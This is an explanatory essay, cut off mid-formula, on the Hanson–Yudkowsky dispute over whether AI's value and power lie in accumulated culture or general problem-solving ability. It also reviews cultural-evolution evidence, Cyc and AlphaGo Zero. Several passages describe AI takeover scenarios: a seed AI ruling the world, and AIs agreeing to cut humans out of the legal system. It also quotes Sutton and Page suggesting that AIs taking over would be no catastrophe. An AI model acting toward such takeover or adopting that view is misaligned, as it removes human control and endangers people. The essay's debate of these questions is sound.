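# Accumulated culture or general problem-solving ability: where the value of an AI-dominated future lies

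## What is the disagreement about?

Since 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky have disagreed about what humanity has inherited from its past and what it should pass on once artificial intelligence does most of the world's thinking. Hanson emphasizes the knowledge, tools, habits and institutions that people built up in small steps. Yudkowsky emphasizes the general ability to solve problems, which he considers the source of human power over other animals, and which AI developers may eventually build in a much stronger form. Others, including the physicist David Deutsch, see this ability as a source of worth as well as power.

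Hanson teaches at George Mason University. Yudkowsky founded the research group that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and by 2008 he had spent years warning that a powerful AI with the wrong goals would destroy everything people care about. They shared a blog, Overcoming Bias, and argued there through November and December 2008, with guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller. They debated again live in June 2011, according to LessWrong, a forum that grew out of the blog. In 2013, MIRI published the posts and a transcript of the live debate as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

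Most of that book is about sudden takeoff, which the debaters call "foom", in which one AI system quickly rises far above everything else. Heritage comes up only late and for a few pages, but there the two men came closest to arguing about what the future is for. Yudkowsky's account has changed little since. According to *More Was Possible*, a review in Asterisk, roughly the first two thirds of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he published with Nate Soares in 2025, cont ​ain the account he gave between 2005 and 2008.

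### Manuals, doctors and patients

A large hospital has treatment manuals, drug tables, scanners, a routine for handing over patients between shifts and a rule about washing hands. It also relies on medical schools and licensing boards. Nobody on the staff could have invented more than a small part of all this. These are all examples of accumulated content ("content" for short), meaning the knowledge, skills, tools, norms and institutions that people have built up over generations.

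A doctor sees a patient whose symptoms match nothing in the manuals. The doctor guesses at a cause, tests the guess, and tries another when the test rules it out. The next day, the same doctor may work out why the lift keeps stalling and coax a frightened child through an injection. All three tasks draw on general problem-solving ability, the capacity to find ways to reach goals across many unfamiliar kinds of task.

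Architecture means the basic design of a mind or learning system, as opposed to what it has learned. A physician in ancient Rome had much the same brain design as a physician today but knew almost none of what today's physician knows. Architecture is distinct from general ability, and how far it produces that ability is part of the dispute. Yudkowsky thinks a mind is able mostly because of its design, while Hanson thinks it is able mostly because it holds so many facts, routines, strategies and tricks, thousands of them, that each work in some situations.

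Hanson's own definition, from the 2008 exchange, separates content from architecture by how easily a part can be replaced. Content is a system's "small modular features", and architecture is its "most important, least modular features". A hospital's drug table is content because the hospital can replace it overnight, while the way doctors remember things is architecture because nobody can replace it. The definition is awkward for an argument about which of the two matters more, since it makes "most important" part of what architecture means. Issawiki's *Architecture*, an entry in an online wiki on AI safety, describes a case that the definition also leaves unclear, a simple learning program that becomes clever only after long contact with the world and a great deal of computing. The program is short and looks like architecture, but what it ends up knowing is vast and looks like content. The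 wiki's author admits to being unable to tell the two terms apart very well.

Instrumental value is the value a thing has because of what it brings about. The drug table has instrumental value because patients recover when doctors use it, and nobody would miss it if a better table replaced it. Final value, which Yudkowsky calls "terminal" value, is the value a thing has for its own sake. Most people would say that the patients' lives, or what those lives contain, have final value. The doctor's skill is a harder case. Some philosophers would say that even if everyone were permanently healthy, the world would be worse once the last diagnostician forgot how to diagnose.

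### "Two Visions of Heritage"

Hanson posted *Two Visions of Heritage* on 9 December 2008, after a month of argument about growth rates and insights. Yudkowsky had suggested looking deeper for the source of the disagreement, and the post was Hanson's attempt to do so. It compares two visions.

In Hanson's own view, our main heritage from the past consists of accumulated innovations in the design of cells and bodies, the design of human minds, and the working habits of hunting, farming and industrial economies. Competition produced this heritage, and most of it is modular content that accumulated steadily within architectures that changed only occasionally. It contains values as well as beliefs, mostly implicitly. A hospital's triage rule, for example, contains a belief about which injuries kill fastest and a judgment about who ought to wait.

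Older layers of this heritage grow more slowly than newer ones, so people move onto the newer layers when they can. Farmers, for example, left the habits of hunters behind. Hanson guesses that within a century people may also leave biology behind and become "ems" (whole-brain emulations), which are working computer copies of particular human brains. Ems would rely far less on bodies and on the habits of hunters and farmers, but still rely heavily on human minds and industrial ways of working. Later, someone might make AIs by moving the content of minds into new architectures. Beliefs and values would keep changing throughout.

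Hanson expects the present generation to contribute mostly by avoiding disasters, so that the accumulated content survives and grows. With luck, it might also pass on an architectural improvement or two. Some individuals could also survive as "ancients" living at the margins of a far richer world. He doubts that future people would enforce a system of property that gave most income to a few of them. But he thinks future people would probably enforce limited rights, to land or sunlight for example, to keep the peace among themselves, and a tiny fraction of such wealth would be plenty to live on. The danger in this picture is a catastrophe that interrupts the accumulation, though Hanson does not say which catastrophe he has in mind.

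His picture of Yudkowsky's view is deliberately written like scripture. A blind creator, natural selection, eventually makes creatures who can see and love. A small team of geniuses, probably alive today, works out the nature of mind and writes a seed AI, a program able to improve itself. With little warning and little outside help, it grows until it rules the world. It uses its architecture and raw data to reinvent everything, so it needs almost none of what bodies, minds and cultures had accumulated. That heritage can be discarded, except for the team's design and whatever the team told the AI to love. If the team was wise, the AI loves those things forever; if not, the universe becomes "a vast random horror". In this account, Yudkowsky would pass on one architecture and one set of loves, and he fears that the people who choose them will make a mistake.

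Hanson calls his own vision "a dry account" and the other a grand and inspiring saga, and ends by asking how anyone could compare them. He stops short of saying that the saga's drama is a reason to doubt it, but a few days later he wrote that people tend to overestimate the likelihood of dramatic stories.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky's first comment was that the portrait did not represent his views "even poorly". Two days later he posted *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), a list of his positions without the arguments for them, which matches more of the portrait than his comment suggests. He does think that an AI could pass a point after which it improves itself very rapidly, in a week or perhaps two years, and that the result would dominate everything else. He also gives accumulated content a small part in this process. He writes that intelligence depends on how much a mind can learn,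 not how much it already knows, and that it comes mostly from architecture, which comes mostly from deep insights. His example of such an insight is the Bayes net, a diagram of causes and probabilities that lets a program work out what is likely given the evidence.

Hanson went too far in claiming that the AI would start from scratch. On Yudkowsky's account, a well-designed mind needs less data and fewer computing steps than a human, but it still needs data. A few programmers acting as teachers, and later a large supply of electronic text and records, would be enough. Such an AI could read the hospital's manuals like anyone else, so nobody would have to code them in by hand. Cyc, a project that Hanson admired and Yudkowsky thought hopeless, planned to do roughly that by having people type common-sense knowledge into a computer.

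Hanson's account of Yudkowsky's view is seriously wrong about whose values the AI would serve. Hanson describes an AI that loves whatever its makers want it to love, which would probably include themselves, their descendants and their associates. Yudkowsky answers that the makers must not write their own ideals into it, whether libertarianism, socialism or making people happy. They should have it work out what the whole human species would want in "reflective equilibrium", the state in which people's principles and particular judgments no longer conflict, and then take its goals from wherever those wants cohere. He calls this scheme coherent extrapolated volition. He personally hopes that a good superintelligence would set up better rules for the world, fade into the background and finally vanish, but he says he is not allowed to program even that into it.

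Hanson replied that wanting an AI to follow a process that weighs everyone's wishes is still wanting something in particular, and that many people would treat an attempt to put such an AI in charge as an act of war. Yudkowsky answered that someone who cuts a pie into three equal shares is not on the same moral level as someone who grabs the whole pie, even though both act on what they value. This addresses the charge of selfishness but not the complaint about consent, because the other people never agreed on who should cut the pie.

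In *Not Taking Over the World*, posted on 15 December, Yudkowsky asks what you would do with unlimited power. He argues that doing nothing is also a choice, since it leaves sick people sick. He also argues that an AI's builder cannot just say that humanity has passed the torch to a new kind of person. In the thought experiment, the builder could have made a device that feels nothing, and so must justify making a person instead. Hanson's reply was much milder than *Two Visions of Heritage* would suggest. He said he would think very carefully, look for good advice and make no sudden moves. He had no objection to someone working on plans of this kind, but he objected to people overestimating the chance of needing them and so neglecting other futures.

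### When values change

Hanson and Yudkowsky had already found a deeper difference in the comments under *Two Visions of Heritage*. Hanson had written that beliefs and values would keep changing, and Yudkowsky asked why this did not bother him. He reasoned that a future in which almost nobody shares your values should contain very little that you value, unless there are good things that almost any future agents would bring about. He asked what those things were. If there were none, he argued, Hanson had described a universe empty of value, and people should take almost any risk to prevent it.

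Hanson replied that his vision was "of a universe as it is", not as he wanted it to be. He gave an example of changed values: ems who are only mildly upset at dying when other recent copies of them live on. He could see why they would feel that way, and it did not seem terrible to him.

This is a mild example, because ems are copies of human beings, and a person can come to accept their attitude to death without giving up much else. Yudkowsky had also asked which changes Hanson would count as a disaster, and Hanson named none. Still, his reply shows that he is forecasting a future he is fairly relaxed about, whereas Yudkowsky is forecasting one he has a plan to prevent. Their disagreement also does not depend on a sudden takeoff, since Yudkowsky thought Hanson's future might be worthless even though it arrives gradually and through ordinary competition.

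Yudkowsky gave his reasons the next month in *Value is Fragile* (2009), where he writes that a future needs "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". Metamorals are the standards by which people revise their morals. So Yudkowsky also has a heritage to protect, which Hanson's description of his view had left out. It is narrower than Hanson's, and he thinks nearly everything of value depends on it. If one component is lost, he argues, the rest may be worth nothing. Minds with every human value except boredom might replay a single best experience forever. He expects the usual result of losing this inheritance to be dull and pointless, rather than the strange horror Hanson had ascribed to him.

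Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written about a later round of the dispute, describes how Hanson came to ask why AIs should be singled out, when future humans left to themselves may also end up with values far from ours. Carlsmith finds parts of Hanson's critique unconvincing, but he thinks this point exposes a gap in the fragility argument. As he reconstructs that argument, small differences in goals lead to worthless outcomes once a powerful enough agent pursues them, and this applies to differences between humans too. Some of Carlsmith's friends are content with endless repetition or with bliss inside a simulation, and by Yudkowsky's standard they would ruin the future as well. Yudkowsky rejects that conclusion, but to avoid it he needs a further premise, such as that human values would converge if people thought for long enough. Carlsmith notes that nobody has yet defended that premise.

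### Capability, worth and risk

Hanson and Yudkowsky were answering three questions at once: what makes minds and societies capable, what is good in itself, and how dangerous the transition to AI is. People often argue as if answering the first settled the other two.

Knowing what made humans capable does not settle what is worth valuing. A hospital's oxygen supply may keep half the ward alive, but nobody thinks the hospital exists for the sake of oxygen. Similarly, a historian could prove that accumulated content accounts for nearly all of humans' rise above chimpanzees, and a reader could accept the proof while valuing that content only as a means to people's lives. Yudkowsky came to draw the same distinction about intelligence. In *Not Taking Over the World*, he recalls thinking in his youth that being smart was good, and that getting as smart as possible as fast as possible was therefore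 best. Then he imagined having infinite computing power, so that he could always make his mind larger, and realized that making it larger did not settle what any of it was for. He stopped seeing intelligence as the goal but still thought it was just as powerful.

The dispute over how AI becomes capable also does not settle how dangerous it would be to humans. Even if Hanson is right that AI improves by accumulating content that many firms share, so that no single system leaps ahead, AIs as a group could still leave humans far behind, as Yudkowsky pointed out to him. Yudkowsky added that the AIs could then find it easy to agree to cut humans, who would be slow and defenceless, out of the legal system. Hanson answered that AIs would need the same institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and would not want to endanger them by turning on humans. This argument is about law and coordination,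 and depends little on the relative importance of content and architecture. Although Hanson doubts that AI will take off suddenly, Hanania reports in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* that he expects artificial life to take over the earth eventually, with rulers unlikely to be much like us.

People can also agree about what is coming and disagree about whether it would be a loss. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) quote Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton imagines AIs taking over and killing everyone, and asks, "is it so bad?" They also cite a *New York Times* account of an argument between Elon Musk and Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. Page foresaw many kinds of intelligence competing for resources, with the best winning, and accused Musk of favouring his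 own species.

Yudkowsky thinks general ability confers great power, but he locates worth in human goals. *Value is Fragile* describes an AI that makes genuine discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. He is unsure whether such an AI is possible, but if it is, he considers a universe full of them worthless, however good they are at solving problems. But he and Soares say that they care about minds of any kind, want humanity to build superintelligence someday, and would find a civilization locked forever into the values of 21st-century humans dystopian. They deny only that any sufficiently smart mind would automatically bring about a good future. Deutsch, by contrast, bases moral standing on the ability itself. In his view, anything that can create new explanations is a person, whatever it is made of.

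| | What makes minds and societies capable? | What is good in itself? | How dangerous is the transition to AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Mostly accumulated content, with occasional changes of architecture | Offers no fixed list, and expects values to go on changing | Large changes, probably spread across many actors; one AI taking over suddenly is unlikely |
| Yudkowsky | General problem-solving ability, which comes mostly from architecture | What human morals point to, including enjoyment, novelty and care for other minds | Extreme; by default nearly everything of value is lost |
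| Deutsch | The ability to create explanations, in societies that tolerate criticism | Gives moral standing to anything that has this ability | Fears the coercion of thinking machines more than their intelligence |
| Page | Competition among many kinds of intelligence | Does not favour humans over digital minds | Losing to a better intelligence would be no catastrophe |

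## Did shared knowledge or individual intelligence give humans their power?

Over the last 60,000 years, humans have settled every kind of habitat on land, while chimpanzees have stayed in the forests and savannas of Africa. Hanson and Yudkowsky each base conclusions about AI on an explanation of this difference. Anthropologists and psychologists have also long argued about its cause, mostly without AI in mind, and have gathered a good deal of evidence.

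The anthropologists Robert Boyd and Joseph Henrich and the ecologist Peter Richerson give most of the credit for humans' power to cumulative culture. In this kind of social learning, each generation adds to what it received, until people have tools that no one person could have invented. On their account, people copy whoever seems successful, a few copies happen to be better than the original, and others then copy those. Over many generations this can produce an excellent bow, even if no bow maker ever understands why it is excellent.

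The psychologist Steven Pinker credits individual reasoning with much more of humans' power. He says humans occupy a "cognitive niche", meaning that they live by working out causes and effects, making plans and telling each other what they have learned. According to Arizona State University's *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021), supporters of this view expect people to refine most inventions within a single lifetime, and to need causal understanding both to invent things and to pass them on. Neither Pinker nor Boyd denies that people both think and learn from each other, but they disagree about how much of the bow's design came from individual reasoning.

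### How a population gains or loses a skill

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, expressed the cultural account as a short mathematical model. Suppose that N people are learning to make fishing nets. Each has a skill level, z, which covers knowledge as well as dexterity, as Henrich (2006) later explained. Everyone tries to copy the best net maker. Most fall short because they see only the hand movements and the finished net and have to guess the rest.

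The most common result is a skill level that is α below the best net maker's. Results vary from learner to learner, and β measures how widely. A few learners, through luck or a successful experiment, become better than the person they copied. Henrich draws the results from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side.

Average skill then changes for two reasons. Copying the best person instead of an average one raises it, and the gap between the best and the average is wider in a larger group. With a Gumbel distribution, this gap is β ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. Imperfect copying pulls average skill back down. The loss is α minus 0.577β, because the long upper tail puts the average result slightly above the most common one. Together, these give the change in average skill per generation:

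Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Average skill rises only if N, the number of learners, is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577). For a skill with α/β = 7, that means about 620 learners. With 800 learners, average skill grows by about 0.26β per generation, and with 400 it shrinks by about 0.43β. A slightly harder skill needs far more learners, about 1,670 at α/β = 8 and about 4,550 at α/β = 9.

A larger β helps because it makes copies vary more, and a group can improve by copying its best member only if that member is better than the rest.

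Better brains would make a great difference in Henrich's model, although people usually cite it in favour of culture and against brains. Both α and β depend partly on how minds learn. If a species became better at copying, so that α fell by an amount equal to β, it would gain as much as if its population had grown to 2.7 times its size. Henrich assumes that all human groups have the same mental abilities. This is reasonable for comparing human societies, but it means the model leaves out whatever separates human brains from those of chimpanzees.

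### The dispute over Tasmania

Henrich built the model to explain Tasmania's small toolkit. People walked to Tasmania from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and the rising sea cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tools. Aboriginal Australians, 200 kilometres to the north, had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers and several kinds of net.

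Henrich thinks the Tasmanians had lost some of what their ancestors knew. At the Rocky Cape site, stone tools outnumbered bone tools by three to one 7,000 years ago and by fifteen to one 4,000 years ago, and the bone tools disappeared soon afterwards. Fish bones disappeared from the record at around the same time, although some archaeologists suspect that the fish bones came from the stomachs of seals and that the Tasmanians never fished.

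Henrich takes an estimated 4,000 Tasmanians, counts only one sex because men and women did different work, excludes children and the old, and gets about 800 learners. By his formula, 800 learners can keep improving any skill with α/β below about 7.3, while 4,000 could keep improving skills up to about 8.9. Isolated Tasmanians would therefore have gradually lost the harder skills but not the easier ones. This fits the fact that their stone tools became somewhat finer while their bone tools were disappearing.

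Other archaeologists have suggested that the Tasmanians made sensible choices for a cold, wet island, and that grease and ochre may have kept them warmer than clothes. Henrich answers that people in Tierra del Fuego, which is further south and also cold and windy, used bows, seal nets, barbed spears and sewn capes. Making one of their bone-tipped arrows took 14 steps and seven tools.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject Henrich's account of what happened in Tasmania. They point out that bone points are the only kind of object the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Long after giving them up, Tasmanians were still weaving baskets, building waterproof shelters and learning a large body of songs and dances.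 If harder skills disappear first, Tasmanians should have stopped weaving baskets before they stopped making bone points.

The two sides even describe the boats differently. Vaesen and his co-authors list seaworthy bark canoes among the Tasmanian items that were harder to make, but Henrich describes crude rafts that women often had to tow while swimming. Clothing, nets and wooden tools rarely survive in the ground, so archaeologists may never learn how many of the missing items the Tasmanians once had.

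*Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, the reply by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, leaves Tasmania to a separate paper and says that little in the theory depends on it. That is true of the mathematics, but the reply does not defend the theory's most famous example.

Vaesen and his co-authors argue that people in small societies learn mostly from their parents, and that population size stops mattering when everyone does so. Henrich had already covered this case in 2004. If people copy the most skilled person only some of the time and their parents otherwise, skill changes more slowly, but the population size needed for it to improve stays the same. Population size stops mattering only if nobody ever copies anyone more successful than a parent. That seems unlikely, since Aka foragers in central Africa, for example, learn from great hunters as well as from their parents.

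The shape of the curve matters less than critics had suspected. In an earlier paper, *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, Vaesen replaced the Gumbel distribution with an ordinary bell curve and got broadly the same result, with a somewhat lower risk of loss. A more serious problem is that Henrich's model does not allow for practice. People who notice that their nets are getting worse can spend longer learning to make them.

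### Do larger groups make better tools?

Vaesen and colleagues found eight field studies that tested population size alongside at least one other explanation for complex tools. Two of them, one covering ten groups in Oceania and the other 45 small food-producing societies, found that larger populations had more complex tools. The other six found no such link, and most of them pointed to environmental risk instead. Collard is one of the leading sceptics of the link, but Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) did find one in 40 farming and herding groups, even after allowing for the risk that food would run out.

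The effect therefore shows up mainly among people who produce their own food. Henrich and colleagues argue that it is missing among foragers because researchers counted the wrong people. The theory is about everyone who shares information, and foragers who often visit other bands may learn from many more people than a census of their own group would include.

*Insights into drivers of mobility and cultural dynamics of African hunter–gatherers* reports a simulation that fits this explanation. Population size and cultural complexity had a correlation of 0.27 when distant groups seldom adopted each other's practices, and 0.47 when they often did. But a simulation cannot show that real foragers had such contacts, and until someone measures them, defenders of the theory can explain away almost any negative result.

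Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because researchers decide who can learn from whom. The evolutionary biologist Maxime Derex and his team sorted 366 male students into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16, according to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*. Each student watched a video on how to make an arrowhead or a fishing net, then spent 15 rounds of a computer game trying to draw one. The nets were harder to draw but earned more. Between rounds, students could see the scores of others in their group and study one member's method.

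Science News' *Bigger numbers, not better brains, smarten human cultures* reported in 2013 that the larger groups developed more effective designs. However, Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that the larger groups had done worse. Other researchers, including Kempe and Mesoudi (2014) in *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, have run experiments that found a benefit from larger groups.

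Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, got the opposite result with paper planes. Their 543 students worked in chains of eight generations. Each student looked at one, two or four planes from the previous generation and then built one. When students saw one plane, flights became 1.21 metres longer by the eighth generation. With two planes, flights became 0.22 metres longer, and with four they became 0.23 metres shorter, but neither of these two changes was statistically distinguishable from zero.

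The students with four planes did have better examples available, and they tended to copy the planes that flew furthest. But they copied less accurately, perhaps because they could not keep four designs in mind. Unlike Derex's players, they had to look at every plane, including the bad ones. So a large group seems to help most when learners can find the best example and ignore the rest, as Henrich's model assumes they do.

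Fay's team also asked some students to build eight planes each without seeing anyone else's. Their flight distances improved by 1.38 metres, about as much as in a chain of eight people who built one plane each. But a paper plane is simple enough for one person to improve in an afternoon, while the cultural account is about things like bows, which people have been improving for thousands of years.

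### Making things that nobody understands

The Hadza of northern Tanzania still hunt with bows. Over 95% of the men own one, and boys start making their own at about three. Jacob Harris and Brian Wood lived with Hadza hunters for several months, and with Boyd they tested how well bow makers understand their bows. They interviewed 64 skilled makers, aged 15 to 77, in five camps. One question was whether an arrow would fly faster, slower or at the same speed if the bow were harder to pull. Another was about widening the gap between the string and the inside of the bow.

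The makers understood only some of these trade-offs. Older men knew no more than younger ones, and the researchers found no group of experts who understood much more than everyone else. Some features of the bows seemed to come from custom, not from attempts to make them shoot better. These findings support Boyd's side, but Arizona State University quotes Harris as saying the two accounts are compatible, since bow makers were more likely to understand certain key features.

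The interviews are also consistent with Pinker's view, because they record only what bow makers know today. Somebody long ago may have worked out exactly how far the string should sit from the bow, and later makers could have kept the measurement but forgotten the reason for it.

A 2019 experiment by Derex, Boyd and others deals with this objection, because the researchers could watch a design develop from the start. Students in Lille, France, tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible by adjusting the position of a weight on each of its four spokes. They worked in chains of five, and each student had five tries, then passed the last two designs and their scores to the next student. Across 14 chains, the time fell from about 29 seconds for the first students' final wheels to about 25 for the fifth students'. The fastest possible wheel would have taken about 23.

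After finishing, each student looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would win. The first students in the chains got about 4.6 right on average, and the last about 4.5. The students' understanding had not improved, even though the wheels had become much better.

In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory of how the wheel worked, but this didn't make their wheels faster. A wheel's speed depends on how far the weights sit from the axle and where the wheel's centre of mass lies, and most of the theories were wrong or covered only one of these. Students who inherited a theory about one factor understood that factor better and the other worse, probably because they stopped trying designs that would have taught them about the other.

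However, the students favoured arrangements that were likely to work from the start, so their intuitions saved them many wasted tries. In an earlier experiment, Derex and Boyd found that reasoning was important in producing new designs, although groups still made more complex things than individuals given the same amount of time. The wheel is also a far simpler problem than a bow. Even so, the wheel results count against the idea that people can only improve what they understand.

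### Deutsch on why creativity evolved

In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch argues that copying takes more thought than either side of this debate assumes. He says people cannot imitate a complex new behaviour unless they understand what its parts are for. A child who watches someone make fire has to guess why the person cuts a groove in the wood and puts dry kindling in it. Most first guesses are wrong, so the child also has to criticize and replace them. Deutsch considers this guessing and correcting to be creativity, the same process scientists use to invent theories.

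The wheel experiment is compatible with this. The students did not understand the physics, but they knew that the wheel was meant to reach the bottom quickly and that the weights were there to be moved. That may be enough understanding for copying, but it is much less than invention requires on Pinker's account.

Deutsch then argues that natural selection originally favoured creativity, the ability he values most in people, because it let them preserve and copy what their culture already knew. The usual explanation is that inventive people had an advantage. But for hundreds of thousands of years almost nothing changed within a lifetime, so hardly anyone could have benefited from progress.

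But people who could think creatively should have invented things at least by accident. Deutsch argues that early cultures prevented this by training children to dread anything new, with a thoroughness that is now hard to imagine. He infers this from the lack of progress and gives no direct evidence of how prehistoric parents treated their children.

A less grim explanation, based on Henrich's formula, is that people in small, scattered groups may have lost about as much through bad copying as they gained through good ideas. Deutsch accepts that larger populations speed up progress but denies that population has ever been the biggest factor, citing ancient Athens. Athens does show that population size is not enough, but it also had plenty of contact with other cities, which matters in Henrich's account too.

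### The argument over chimpanzees

In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Some tests were about the physical world, such as finding a hidden reward, judging which of two amounts was larger or using a stick to reach something. The children and the chimpanzees each got about 68% of these right, and the orangutans about 59%. On the social tests, such as solving a problem after watching someone else solve it, the children got about 74% right and the apes only about a third.

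At that age, human children are not much better than chimpanzees at reasoning about objects but are far better at learning from others, as Henrich would expect. However, the experimenters were human, which may have put the apes at a disadvantage in the social tests, and a toddler's brain is far from fully grown. The result also doesn't settle the disagreement between Hanson and Yudkowsky, because a talent for learning from others could be part of the brain's design.

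In the 2011 live debate, Yudkowsky argued that humans had completely dominated chimpanzees and that a chimpanzee cannot work as a scientist in human society. He took both facts as signs that a better brain design can bring enormous power and that AI researchers may still have such designs to find. Hanson replied in *Debating Yudkowsky*, a post he wrote afterward, that he thinks the main human advantage was accumulating insights through culture. Chimpanzees have some culture, but language made human culture more precise and easier to carry around, and free hands and wider ranges gave humans more use for it.

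Hanson adds that culture brings only small benefits until it has enough support, after which the benefits grow quickly. A modest difference between two species could therefore have put only one of them above this threshold. He says no great advance in brain design is needed to explain why humans won.

His reply about scientists is weaker. He points out that people of low intelligence cannot do science either, and nobody thinks their brains have a different architecture. He says chimpanzees seem bright enough for simple jobs and fail at them because most wild animals refuse to take orders. But chimpanzees raised in human homes, hearing human language from infancy, have never learned to hold a conversation. Unwillingness to take orders does not seem enough to explain why they absorbed so little of the content available to them.

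Hanson is more convincing on the history of science. Yudkowsky had argued that the invention of science allowed progress in many fields at once. Hanson replied that people had probably tried similar things many times before, in communities that were too small, and that nobody's brain had to change for science to succeed.

The philosopher Magnus Vinding goes further than Hanson. In *Response to a Conversation on “Intelligence”*, he denies that any single thing called intelligence lies behind human power. He lists upright walking, vocal cords, skilled hands and a brain that can acquire culture, and treats them all as tools. He was answering the suggestion that humans had passed a threshold of intelligence beyond which a species gets the full benefit of culture. He objects that abilities vary along many dimensions, and that chimpanzees outdo humans on some of them. This is a fair warning against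 treating intelligence as a single quantity, but he has not ruled out a threshold, because several abilities can work together to produce one.

Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast on AI risk and has debated Hanson there, argues that human power came from individual intelligence. He describes culture as "multiple brains passing notes", and says each idea still has to be understood inside one brain, which passing notes cannot accomplish. He is fairly confident that if apes had better brains, a better ape culture and rapid growth would follow, whereas ape culture without better brains would make no progress.

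Shapira is right that notes are useless to a creature that cannot read them. But the students in Lille built fast wheels that none of them understood, so useful knowledge can build up across a series of notes without ever being complete in any one brain. Shapira also treats the brain as coming first and then producing culture, while Henrich thinks the two developed together. In Henrich's account, larger brains became more useful as know-how grew, because there was more to learn, and larger brains allowed know-how to grow further. He admits that his explanation of how this loop started is speculative, but if the loop existed, culture helped build the brains that Shapira credits for human power.

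Comparing humans with chimpanzees can't separate the effects of brains and culture, because the species differ in both. Other comparisons hold one of them roughly constant. People today are vastly more powerful than people 20,000 years ago but have much the same brains, so accumulated culture must explain nearly all of that difference. A chimpanzee raised in a human home is surrounded by human culture and still learns little, so the brain must explain most of the difference between that chimpanzee and a human. Hanson's argument for culture is therefore strong as an explanation of how humans became more powerful over time, and Yudkowsky's argument for intelligence is strong as an explanation of why this happened to humans and not to other species.

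### Would an AI face the same limits?

We might learn little about AI even from a complete explanation of human success. People need culture partly because their brains are limited in size and their lives are short. Most of what they know is lost when they die, and the next generation has to learn it again by watching and guessing. An AI can run on more machines and does not grow old, and its developers can copy it exactly.

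In Henrich's formula, exact copying makes both α and β zero. Skill then never falls, however few learners there are, so an AI could not lose knowledge the way Henrich thinks the Tasmanians did. But skill never rises either, because exact copying removes lucky errors as well as unlucky ones. Improvements would have to come from other sources, such as the AI's own experiments or further training. So even if Henrich is entirely right about humans, a single AI might still accumulate knowledge without a society.

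Even if Yudkowsky is right about human brains, he could be wrong about AI, because a large jump in ability between apes and humans does not show that there is another one for AI researchers to find. Human progress is also slow partly because physical tests take time. A wheel takes half a minute to roll down the track whoever designed it, and testing a new kind of bow may take a season of hunting. A better thinker needs fewer trials, and can sometimes replace them with calculation, but will usually need some.

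Ngo and Yudkowsky (2021) argued about this in an online conversation. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, once found it fairly convincing that AIs would quickly pull ahead because humans had, but he became less convinced after studying how humans did it. He thinks culture was a sharp threshold for early humans because there was no other intelligent species to learn it from. AIs arrive in a world that already has a culture, and language models start by learning from human writing. People will also do whatever AIs cannot yet do, so Ngo expects fewer sudden jumps.

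Yudkowsky replied that AIs will have advantages that humans lacked. Human brains "don't scale and mesh", whereas developers may be able to run an AI at a larger and larger scale and join the parts together. Ngo objected that it was hard to improve a neural network by giving it more computing power after training. The objection was reasonable in 2021, but developers have since learned to do this.

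Yudkowsky also argued that complicated histories usually contain thresholds, and that the history of AI looks smooth only to people who do not yet know its details. He took human history as a reason to expect some strange thresholds in AI too, though probably different ones. That is a reason not to count on steady progress, but no one can work out from human history where the thresholds in AI are.

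## Do AI systems get their abilities from human knowledge or from general learning?

In 2008 no computer program could hold a sensible conversation, so Hanson and Yudkowsky had to guess what a capable AI would consist of. By 2011 Hanson was predicting that future AIs would get their abilities mainly from "vast mental content and computational resources". Yudkowsky expected that a few deep insights, perhaps ten, would take AI from below human level to above it.

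They disagreed most sharply about Cyc, the database of common sense that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in 1984. In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) reported that his team had put a person-century of work into it and entered about a million axioms by hand. An axiom might link "Bob" to "engineer" through the relation "works as". A separate program chained such statements to draw conclusions.

Lenat had earlier built Eurisko, a program that revised its own rules, and concluded from it that AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. Hanson found this plausible. He expected serious AI builders to import Cyc's contents, and thought AIs would be able to use Cyc long before they could use ordinary human writing.

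Yudkowsky thought that Cyc, a hand-built database of common-sense knowledge, contained almost nothing for another AI to import. He proposed replacing every English word in an AI with a random symbol and seeing what it could still do. A chess program would play as well as before. Cyc would still link its symbols to one another, but nothing in it would connect them to the things they were meant to represent.

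Yudkowsky was right about Cyc. AIs learned to use ordinary writing first, and no leading language model needs Lenat's axioms. But Cyc's failure shows only that typing knowledge into a machine was a bad way to supply it. Hanson could still be right about how much knowledge the machine needs.

### A Go player that never saw a human game

In 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, at the board game Go. AlphaGo had started by learning from the moves of human experts, but its successor AlphaGo Zero, introduced in 2017, learned without them.

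According to *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, the program started with the rules, a scoring method, an input shaped like the board, and the fact that a Go position is equivalent when rotated or reflected. It had to discover everything else by playing against itself.

A neural network looks at a position and produces a probability p for each possible move and an estimate v of the final result. A search program then explores 1,600 continuations, mostly through moves that the network rates highly or that have turned out well so far. The share of the search that each move receives gives a second set of probabilities, π. These are usually better than p because the search has looked ahead. The program picks its moves from π until the game ends, with a result z of +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network to make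 this quantity smaller:

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

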